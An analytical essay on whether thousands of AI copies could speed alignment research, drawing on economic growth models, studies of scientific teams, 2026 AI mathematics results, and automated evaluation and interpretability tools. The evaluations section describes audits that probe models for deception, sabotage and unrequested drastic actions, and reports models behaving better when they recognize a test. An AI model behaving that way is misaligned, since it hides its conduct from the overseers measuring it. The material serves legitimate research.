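In two imaginary fields, the average idea is worth 2 points. In the first, idea quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 point. In the second, it follows a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea is worth more than x points is 1/x² for any x above 1. Most ideas in the second field are worth less than the average, but 1 in 100 is worth more than 10 points and 1 in 10,000 is worth more than 100. The table gives the expected value of the best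 idea.

| Independent attempts | Bell curve | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 56.1 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts adds less than one point under the bell curve but triples the result under the heavy tail. With the heavy tail, the value of the best idea grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, which is equivalent to a λ of one half. The heavy-tailed figures are averages that include some very lucky teams, and a typical team with 1,000 attempts would get about 38. Small variations on a known training method might well roughly follow a bell curve. New directions might have a heavy tail, with a few worth more than all the others together, but that is a guess.

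The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not. Trammell writes that today's AI systems show much less variety of thought than a human team of the same size, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. Suppose that the quality of each attempt has one part that all the copies share and a part of its own. If the correlation between attempts is ρ (rho), the best attempt beats the average by √(1 − ρ) times as much as it would if the attempts were independent. With a correlation of 0.75, the gain is half as large. On the bell curve, the best of a thousand copies then beats the average by 1.6 standard deviations instead of 3.2, the same gain as from twelve independent researchers.

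The effect of outright repetition is easier to calculate. One commenter on the slow-corporation comparison, discussed below, worried that 1,000 AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times each. That would leave only 20 effective attempts, and in the heavy-tailed field the best idea would be worth about 8 points instead of 56. Repetition therefore reduces the value of the best idea most in the kind of field where extra attempts are most valuable. Operators can try to reduce repetition, as Anthropic did by giving its nine AARs different starting prompts. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

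Someone also has to recognize the best attempt. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the gain halves again for the same reason. A thousand copies that think alike and have such a judge do about as well as three independent researchers whose results anyone can rank correctly.

Best-of-N search improves a single step but doesn't replace a sequence of steps. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 attempts gains 3.2 standard deviations over the average. Ten batches of 100, each starting from the best result of the batch before, gain 2.5 per batch, or 25 in total. That total assumes there is as much room for improvement in the tenth batch as in the first, which is optimistic. Still, if results build on each other, the same thousand attempts gain far more in successive batches than in a single one, though they take ten times as long.

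### When computing power runs short

The models so far treat labor as the only input that could be scarce. Experiments also need chips, and chips that run copies can't run experiments at the same time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore adds compute to the growth equation. It combines research labor and research compute into a single amount of effort, then raises that amount to the power λ, with λ at most 1.

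The effect of adding labor depends on how well labor can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the two have equal weight, and labor increases to 100 times its original level while compute stays fixed. If labor can fully replace compute, effort rises to about 50 times its original level. If labor can partly replace compute, with the two combining as a geometric mean, effort rises to 10 times its original level and would keep rising with more labor. If they combine as a harmonic mean, in which the scarcer input dominates, effort doesn't quite double, and even a million times the labor would not double it. The duplication penalty reduces these gains further.

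Researchers with a lot of time to think could get more from each experiment by designing it better, or by working out on paper which ones to skip. But they may need to experiment on large models specifically. Chan and colleagues report that, based on limited data, software improvements alone could not set off an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. A capability hold would ease that problem because the models being studied would stop growing.

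*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, treats compute as one bottleneck among many. In his model, a research project consists of many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. What AI adds depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the fast ones. The parameter θ (theta) represents this last factor. At θ = 1 the tasks combine as an ordinary average, so excellent work on one makes up for poor work on another. At θ = −1 they combine as a harmonic mean, which is also how Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts.

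If θ is −1 and a third of the research budget goes to machines, making the machines infinitely good at what they already do speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.25. The machines' tasks then cost nothing, so their third of the budget can go to the human tasks, which get 1.5 times the money and go 1.5 times as fast. The machines' tasks also no longer slow overall progress, which gives another factor of 1.5.

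If AI also takes over a quarter of the humans' tasks, the limit on acceleration rises to 4 times. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225 times. For a tenfold acceleration, AI has to take over about half of the humans' tasks, however well it does its other tasks.

Jones was thinking of smarter machines, but running more copies of the same AI, or cheaper ones, has a similar effect in his equations. It lowers the cost of the tasks that AI can do without adding to them. Better tools or instructions can add some tasks, but if the AI's ability is fixed, the set of tasks it can do stays nearly the same. So if alignment research includes many tasks that present models can't do, the value of 100,000 copies depends mainly on how many people are available to do those tasks.

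Some evidence supports the choice of θ. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated it in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a value of about −1 for the median field. But that study compared teams with different people, not different machines. Jones also argues from his own experience that a computer takes a minute to do a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He expects far more from AI in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, than in drug development or particle physics. Alignment research includes both kinds of work.

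### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to get around the lack of data by asking readers to imagine a worse company. The three AI developers in their scenario have the same total computing power, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year, but differ in their staff and in how long they have to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
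|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | today's median | today's mix | world's top 100 |

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three hypothetical companies. NormalCorp has a year to do its research, while SlowCorp has fewer researchers and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, so they fit 50 years of work into one. Most people feel that SlowCorp would get very little done, and Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match it in a tenth of a year or less. If having so much less time and staff is a severe handicap, having that much more should be a comparable advantage. They estimate that AutomatedCorp would progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little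 has to explain why extra labor would stop being useful at just the level today's companies have reached.

Because duplication gets worse as a company grows, SlowCorp's staff is set at only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's, but AutomatedCorp's at 50 times larger. This amounts to a λ of 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, so each step changes effective labor by a factor of about three.

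Some readers thought that even this overestimated large teams. The commenter with the 20 repeated insights expected the difficulty of allocating effort and combining results to grow faster than the number of groups, and preferred a speed-up of 10 to one of 20. A defender of the post replied that the AIs in the example are also 50 times faster and more capable. With a λ of 0.4, 50 times the workers are worth only about as much as making the existing ones 5 times faster, so the extra speed matters much more than the extra workers. The 0.4 was the harshest penalty the defender had heard of, and it apparently came from studies of software engineering. Another reader suggested measuring the width and depth of dependency graphs for AI research, since otherwise people were only comparing intuitions. The defender doubted that people would learn much more from the graphs than from looking at how parallel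 AI research already is.

This argument about λ matters less for AutomatedCorp than it seems to, because its staff think 50 times faster regardless of how much the increase in headcount adds. A 50-fold increase in staff would be worth a factor of 15 if λ is 0.7 and a factor of 3 if λ is 0.3. It would be worth almost nothing if Trammell's ceiling is near the present size of these companies. Greenblatt and Lifland's guess of 20 is well below 50, which makes sense for a company with no more compute than its rival.

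A more damaging objection, also in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, is that SlowCorp would do badly partly because of a sudden shock, while AutomatedCorp gets no corresponding bonus. Companies have adapted to their current ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp suddenly has 625,000 chips per researcher, doesn't know what to do with them, and can't finish a normal training run in a week. If AI development had always been like that, people would have automated far more of the routine work, and SlowCorp would do less badly. The commenter tried to imagine a SlowCorp that had adapted, but had no intuition about it.

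Another reader thought that the real constraint is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, because many ideas that work on small models fail on big ones. It's hard to see, for example, how anybody could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a much weaker language model from 2019. Someone replied that researchers could choose to work at a smaller scale despite this drawback and make much faster progress there. In alignment, a huge workforce could do useful experiments on modest hardware if methods that make small models honest usually work on large ones too.

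AutomatedCorp is also a poor stand-in for a capability hold, because its staff are better, faster and more numerous, whereas a workforce of fixed ability is only faster and more numerous. The guess of 20 is therefore too high for such a workforce, unless present models are already as good as the best human researchers.

### What researchers have measured

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the numbers these models need and what is known about them for AI research in general. Some are fairly well known. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by roughly a factor of three a year, and staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. But an attempt to estimate how well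 labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive, and there are almost no data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

For alignment research, none of these works gives a value for the serial share, λ, β, θ, or the substitution rate between labor and compute. Part of the difficulty is that the growth equations need a unit of progress. Capabilities researchers can measure progress by the computing power required to reach a given level of performance. Alignment research has no comparable unit, except in outcome-gradable tasks, where the score can serve as one.

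The measurements look feasible for those tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. This would be expensive with people but cheaper with AI agents, and Trammell has proposed an experiment with growing teams of agents. Jones would start from the tasks instead, and points to a benchmark that split the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded pieces. The best AI system in his 2025 account could do 21% of them. Researchers could split the replication of 20 alignment papers in the same way to see which pieces AI systems can't yet do.

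The easiest suggestion to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Alignment teams could answer these questions now. If a manager says that twice the researchers would mean 50% more progress, λ is about 0.58, and a hundred times the researchers would speed things up about 15 times. If the answer is 10% more, λ is about 0.14, and a hundred times the researchers wouldn't even double the rate. But a manager who has never directed a thousand copies can only guess whether the tenth doubling would be as useful as the first.

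## What the history of science and recent AI mathematics show

Research managers can only guess what a thousand extra researchers would add. History offers some evidence, because fields have grown many times over and some have suddenly lost their leaders. Soares used this history selectively, citing a few great theorists to argue that new frameworks need one obsessed person or a new generation. Studies of many fields support part of his argument, but AI systems' mathematical results in 2026 count against another part.

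### Small teams and large teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used citations to separate work that starts a new direction from work that extends an old one. For any paper, take all the later papers that cite it or anything in its reference list. Let i be the number that cite only the paper, j the number that cite both the paper and its references, and k the number that cite only the references. Then:

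disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

The score is 1 if everyone who cites the paper stops citing its sources, and −1 if everyone cites the paper and its sources together. A paper with 20, 50 and 30 citations of the three kinds scores −0.3.

As teams grew from one person to 50, papers fell by about 70 percentiles on this measure, software by about 50 and patents by about 30. Much of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same people's work in teams of different sizes. One weakness of the measure is that a longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it. Big teams also form for different jobs, such as building particle detectors, which no one can do alone.

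The finding fits Soares's view that new frameworks come from very few people. It is only a weak argument against a large workforce, because an operator with 100,000 copies could run them as 30,000 small teams. The harder problem might be noticing which teams have found something. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In the larger fields, papers that were already famous received a disproportionate share of citations, and new work rarely displaced them. AI may make this worse. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), submissions of new mathematics papers have doubled in some areas in less than a year, but the value of the extra work is hard to judge.

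### When a field loses its leader

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. Of the 12,935 leading life scientists on their list, 452 died while still active. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists lived.

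After a star scientist died, their collaborators published about 20% less in the subfield, while everyone else published about 8% more. Many of these other scientists had not worked in the subfield before. Within five years the newcomers had made up for the loss. Their papers drew on a different literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

So established scientists do hold back change in a field, as Soares says. But the change took a few years rather than a generation, and much of it came from scientists who already had careers elsewhere. Few of the stars who died had controlled grants or journals, so outsiders probably stayed away because the subfield's insiders shared an outlook and worked mostly with each other. An 8% rise in papers is also a much smaller change than a new framework.

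Copies of an AI system have no careers to protect, which removes one reason for deferring to a famous colleague. But they all have the same training, so none of them is an outsider. The next model might bring a fresh view, but developers can't use it during a capability hold.

### Growing effort and mass collaboration

Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s without raising the growth rate.

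The usual explanation is that ideas get harder to find, so all the extra people were needed. Another possibility, which fits jimrandomh's suspicion about the chip industry, is that each generation of chips had to wait for the one before it, and half as many people would have kept nearly the same pace. These totals fit both explanations. The difference matters for alignment because more copies can keep a hold productive for longer if ideas get harder to find, but not if the work is mostly waiting for earlier steps.

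Mathematicians have tried having many people work on a single theoretical problem. In 2009 Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project by inviting readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns unavoidable patterns in a many-dimensional version of tic-tac-toe. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments and essentially had a proof.

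A later Polymath project shows more clearly what the crowd contributed. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. The eighth Polymath project reduced that bound to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, also working alone, then reached 600 by a different method, which Terence Tao discovered independently at about the same time. A second round of Polymath lowered the bound to 246. The crowd was very quick to improve the bound once someone had found a method, but the two decisive ideas came from individuals.

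### The AI results of 2026

Until 2026, then, the record was roughly what Soares would have expected. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous high for a single year was four.

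djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the rest are proofs, in which one lemma depends on another. If AI mostly found counterexamples, its results could be explained without giving up the idea that theory is slow, because a single failing case disproves a general claim and thousands of workers can try different cases at once.

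Many of the results came on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. Another paper proves that algorithms with very little memory can't solve more problems by making random choices. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% are special cases.

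Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI could work on thousands of problems in parallel, but usually one agent followed one line of thought on each. The release is therefore weak evidence on whether adding researchers can replace time. It suggests that many theoretical problems need much less time than people thought, if the researcher is good enough.

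Some of the results also build on each other. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof uses two other new theorems from the same release. Four more papers in the release cite a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI began training the model on August 28, so these chains of dependent theorems took less than six weeks, which is often less time than human mathematicians take to referee a single paper.

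The announced successes are a selected group. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, repeats Tao's warning that companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens for ten results in August would cost about $2,000 in total. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems in advance from the mathematician Paul Erdős's long list and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none.

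The October release does give the number of attempts. About 9% produced a result, and about 6% a full solution. Nobody knows how many of the other 3,600 or so problems need more time, more copies, a better model or a new concept.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI proved that a breakdown is possible.

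OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents solved the problem. Staff started the agents on September 1, after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents also worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity, and found a case where smoothness breaks down. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used a separate AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, took another 17 hours to write the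 proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check it.

Parallel work clearly saved time in one respect. A single mathematician has to decide whether to look for a proof or a disproof, and may spend years on the wrong one. OpenAI avoided that choice by having different groups try both. Similarly, the team in the ten-day deception project could test twenty measures in the time someone might take to choose one.

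Other parts were serial. The agents working on Navier–Stokes used the Euler solution, so they couldn't have taken that route until it was finished. If the Euler group started with the others, that left about 38 of the 88 hours. No chain of reasoning within the run can have lasted more than 88 hours, which is at most 440 hours of human thought, or eleven 40-hour weeks, using the earlier guess that an AI researcher thinks five times as fast as a person. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about one every 20 minutes per agent if all 10,000 ran throughout. OpenAI reports no second run with fewer agents, so it is unclear whether a thousand agents would have needed 88 hours or several weeks.

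The whole chain of work also took much longer than the AI run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his later work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. Most of the field was using computer simulations to look for a breakdown. Martínez-Zoroa instead built one by hand from an infinite series of smooth layers. By 2023 the two had made the method work for the Euler equations, but only with an external force too irregular to meet the conditions of the prize problem. The remaining step was to make the force smooth.

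Two people with an unfashionable approach supplied the new idea, and a huge team completed it in days. The prime-gap project had the same division of labor. The rumor also helped by suggesting that a solution was within reach. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) wonders whether news that a solution exists might now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of AI work.

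### Six weeks to the Riemann hypothesis

In the second case the new ideas came one after another, and AI supplied many of them. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which gives the best possible control over how the primes are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from Alpöge's announcement, whose timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the full proof on November 16.

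The passage describes the order of the work but not the number of agents. At Alpöge's direction, Alpöge and Claude first tried to combine two ideas that already worked together in a much simpler setting. Alpöge then found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem, and from there Claude "far outpaced" its partner. In one of tens of similar steps, Claude proposed how many times to repeat a central construction, an answer that Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

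*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a report that contrasts these months of guided work with the single prompts behind most of the October results. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, but many of the lemmas may be independent of each other, so its length doesn't measure serial depth. A better measure is the series of insights that each needed the one before, which all came within 41 days.

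This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that deep theory has to take decades. It should also lower confidence in any estimate of how long a chain of theoretical work will take. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters in July 2026 still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. If someone had drawn up Soares's toy model for number theory that month, the hypothesis would have been a natural choice for one of the 25-year pieces.

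### How much carries over to alignment

Soares could answer that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not the kind of work he meant. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, and everybody has since agreed on what would count as a proof. Somebody had to state even the smaller problems properly. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of each problem that Erdős had left ambiguous. Agents can't prove or disprove a statement in Lean until a person or another agent has worked out what it should say.

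Alignment has hardly any statements of that kind. Nobody has written down a theorem whose proof would show that a system far more capable than its overseers is safe to use. Yudkowsky reacted to the Riemann proof by saying that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that everyone who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" is now in the same position. If choosing a measure for the deception project takes five days, these results don't reduce that to one.

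The line between solving problems and inventing concepts is less sharp than this suggests. Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career. She found the proof almost unreadable, but said that it invents "a completely new bizarre code". Other proofs apply known ideas to very different problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognizes a favorite trick of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". AI systems can therefore come up with new concepts quickly when they have a fixed target to test them against. Some of the work that Soares expected to take a generation may be of this kind. The remaining part is choosing the target, and even with the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the direction before Claude took the lead.

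The other difference is that the models kept improving. The model that solved Navier–Stokes was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version of it during the run. Mathematicians had GPT-5.6 and other AI models before the summer. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked on fluid equations for almost a year, using such models heavily, before they had a breakthrough in August. If developers had stopped improving their models in the spring, they would probably have seen few of the 32 results, no matter how many copies they ran.

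A hold that began now would start from a much better position, with models that can already do this work. It would still be unclear how much more copies add once the easier problems are solved. The zero-free region that OpenAI's model found for the zeta function is a small clue. Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of computing, because it did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI could find out more by keeping the model fixed, taking a few hundred of the problems it failed to solve in October, and trying each with one agent for a month and with a thousand agents for an hour.

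## Evaluations, feature labeling, replications and hyperparameter sweeps

Researchers already run AI systems in large numbers on parts of alignment research, though the field has no list of 4,000 stated problems to divide among them. The work usually described as parallel consists of testing how models behave, labeling the features inside them, repeating published experiments, and training a model many times with different settings. A thousand copies of an AI system could start on any of these right away. The value of their results would depend on choices somebody has to make beforehand and on how well anyone can check the results.

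### Evaluations

An evaluation puts a model in some situation and scores what it does. Doing this by hand means building the situation, running the model, reading the transcripts and adding up the results. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool that automates most of these steps. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario, such as one where the model comes across private information that could clear somebody of blame. An AI model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates any software the tested model tries to operate. Another model, the judge, reads the finished conversation and scores it for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other traits.

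In an audit, the unit of work is a single conversation. Each message has to wait for the reply to the one before, but the conversations are independent, so they can all run at once. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditors, which gave 362 conversations for each tested model. Three judges scored every conversation, giving 1,086 scores per model. Merging the scores takes little more than averaging. With enough chips, an audit ten times as large would take about the same time.

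Writing good seeds takes longer. Anthropic's staff spend most of their time listing possible behaviors and scenarios. They draft seeds for the promising ones, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and fix whatever went wrong. Each revision depends on the transcripts from the previous version. Several people can work on different seeds at once, but adding auditors doesn't make any one seed ready sooner.

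Petri 2.0 also addressed the problem that models may behave better when they recognize a test. Anthropic's staff rewrote the existing seeds by hand to make them more realistic. They also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and asks for a new version if it looks implausible. On Claude models, the median reduction in how often they mentioned being tested was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. But several models also seemed to take fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the staff concluded that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more mundane material, so some models missed them. The score had improved even though the models had not, and running the same audit a thousand times would have produced the same misleading score.

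Bloom, a companion tool, automates the writing of scenarios too. A researcher describes a behavior, and one AI agent interprets the description and invents scenarios that might bring the behavior out. Other agents run the conversations in parallel, a judge scores them, and another model summarizes the whole set. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for four behaviors, including sabotage and encouraging users' delusions. They generated three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behavior, or 19,200 conversations in all. Designing, refining and generating the four tests took a few days. The researchers say the most hands-on part is the early phase, when they check whether sample conversations capture what they meant.

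The researchers checked the results in two ways. First, they instructed models to show ten odd behaviors, such as growing ever more cheerful during a conversation, and tested whether Bloom could tell these models from normal ones. It could for every behavior except self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as much. Second, they scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores with those of several AI judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. This is good agreement, but the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by looking at that same model's mistakes. The comparison also used only 40 transcripts, about as many as one person can read in a day or two.

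Larger samples reduce random error but don't correct a flawed measurement method. Suppose a model would deceive its user in 20% of realistic situations. A hundred independent conversations measure this rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and ten thousand reduce the error to 0.4. But if the auditor fails to elicit half of the deception, both samples will center on 10%, and the larger one will only make people more confident in the wrong number. Gupta and colleagues saw an effect of this kind. On a ten-point scale, the increasingly cheerful model scored about six points higher than the normal one when Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 ran the same scenarios.

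The conversations may also not be independent. At one of Bloom's settings, a set of 50 contains only ten distinct scenarios, each in five versions. Gupta and colleagues found that scenarios with a very high or very low average score give nearly the same result every time, so repeating them adds little. A large workforce therefore needs many different scenarios, and models differ in the kinds they write. When asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while other models wrote more partisan ones.

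Cotton-Barratt says that designing the measure is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. He groups it with conceptual work because he can easily imagine AI agents automating the rest of empirical research without automating this part. With Petri and Bloom, a researcher can read sample conversations within minutes of having an idea for a measure. This makes bad measures much faster to discover and shortens each round of revision, though somebody still has to notice what is wrong.

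### Feature labeling

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Many of these numbers come from individual neurons, and a neuron "fires" when its number is far from zero. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers represent. Single neurons seemed hard to understand because many fired on unrelated things, so researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), one feature fires on phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "circle back", and its label describes words for movement or change that often indicate a return.

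An autoencoder can have millions of features, so people can't label them all by hand. The method for automating this dates from 2023, when researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron had fired and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation alone to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of other passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied nearly the same procedure to features. For each feature, GPT-4 read five fragments of text, and the weaker GPT-3.5 made predictions for ten more, which totaled only 640 tokens.

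Paulo and colleagues made the method cheap enough for millions of features. They first recorded when each feature fired over 10 million tokens of text. They then showed an open model 40 short examples for each feature and asked for a label, for about $200 per million features. They also replaced the word-by-word predictions with simpler tests. In "detection", a model reads the label and tries to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the words highlighted in a passage are the words that activate the feature.

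Once the autoencoder is trained and the activations are recorded, each feature can be labeled and scored independently of the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labeled and scored 540 features for about $50, of which $5 went to writing the labels and $45 to scoring them. At those prices, a million features would cost about $93,000.

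Even so, the scores can miss obvious errors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" scores well, because it fits all the passages where the feature fires, and the test includes few passages where "stop" appears but the feature doesn't fire. The problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

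Scores also depend heavily on which passages are sampled. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features from each of two models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that each feature gets the same score every time, and a share of 0 that the scores are all noise. When they reworded the labels, the share was between 0.82 and 0.93 for both detection and the 2023 prediction method. When they drew new passages from the same collection of text, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.18 for detection and to about zero for the 2023 method. The average score over all features hardly moved, so averages alone would not have revealed the problem, but the ten best features in one draw were mostly not the ten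 best in the next.

Extra labor could fix part of this problem. If r is the share for a single draw, the share for the average of n independent draws is:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With detection at 0.18, averaging 20 draws raises the reliability to about 0.81, which is good enough to rank features, but requires 20 times as much scoring. For the 2023 method, averaging doesn't help if the share really is zero, because there are no stable differences to reveal.

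### Why a million labels did not explain a model

Interpretability attracted many researchers in the years when labeling became easy. According to *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, they often overestimated how useful their work was. They could easily find a method that accounted for 40% to 60% of some behavior and gave interesting results, but what matters for safety may only appear once researchers can account for 99%. The essay criticizes the field for having no good measure of progress, so that more work could look like progress indefinitely, but it doesn't say the work was wrong. The field changed course partly because other researchers objected.

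Even perfect labels for an autoencoder's features would leave out whatever the features don't capture. Researchers can measure this loss by replacing a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version of them and testing how well the model still predicts text. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq (2024) estimated that, with the best autoencoders of the time, this usually made the model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a whole chain of computation means doing this at several layers, where the losses can add up.

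It also wasn't clear that a plausible label showed anything about what a model had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

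The largest teams have since changed their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could make measurable progress on. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team there had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together, which has proven difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because developers need such help now. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes. Developers also have real incidents of misbehavior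 to investigate.

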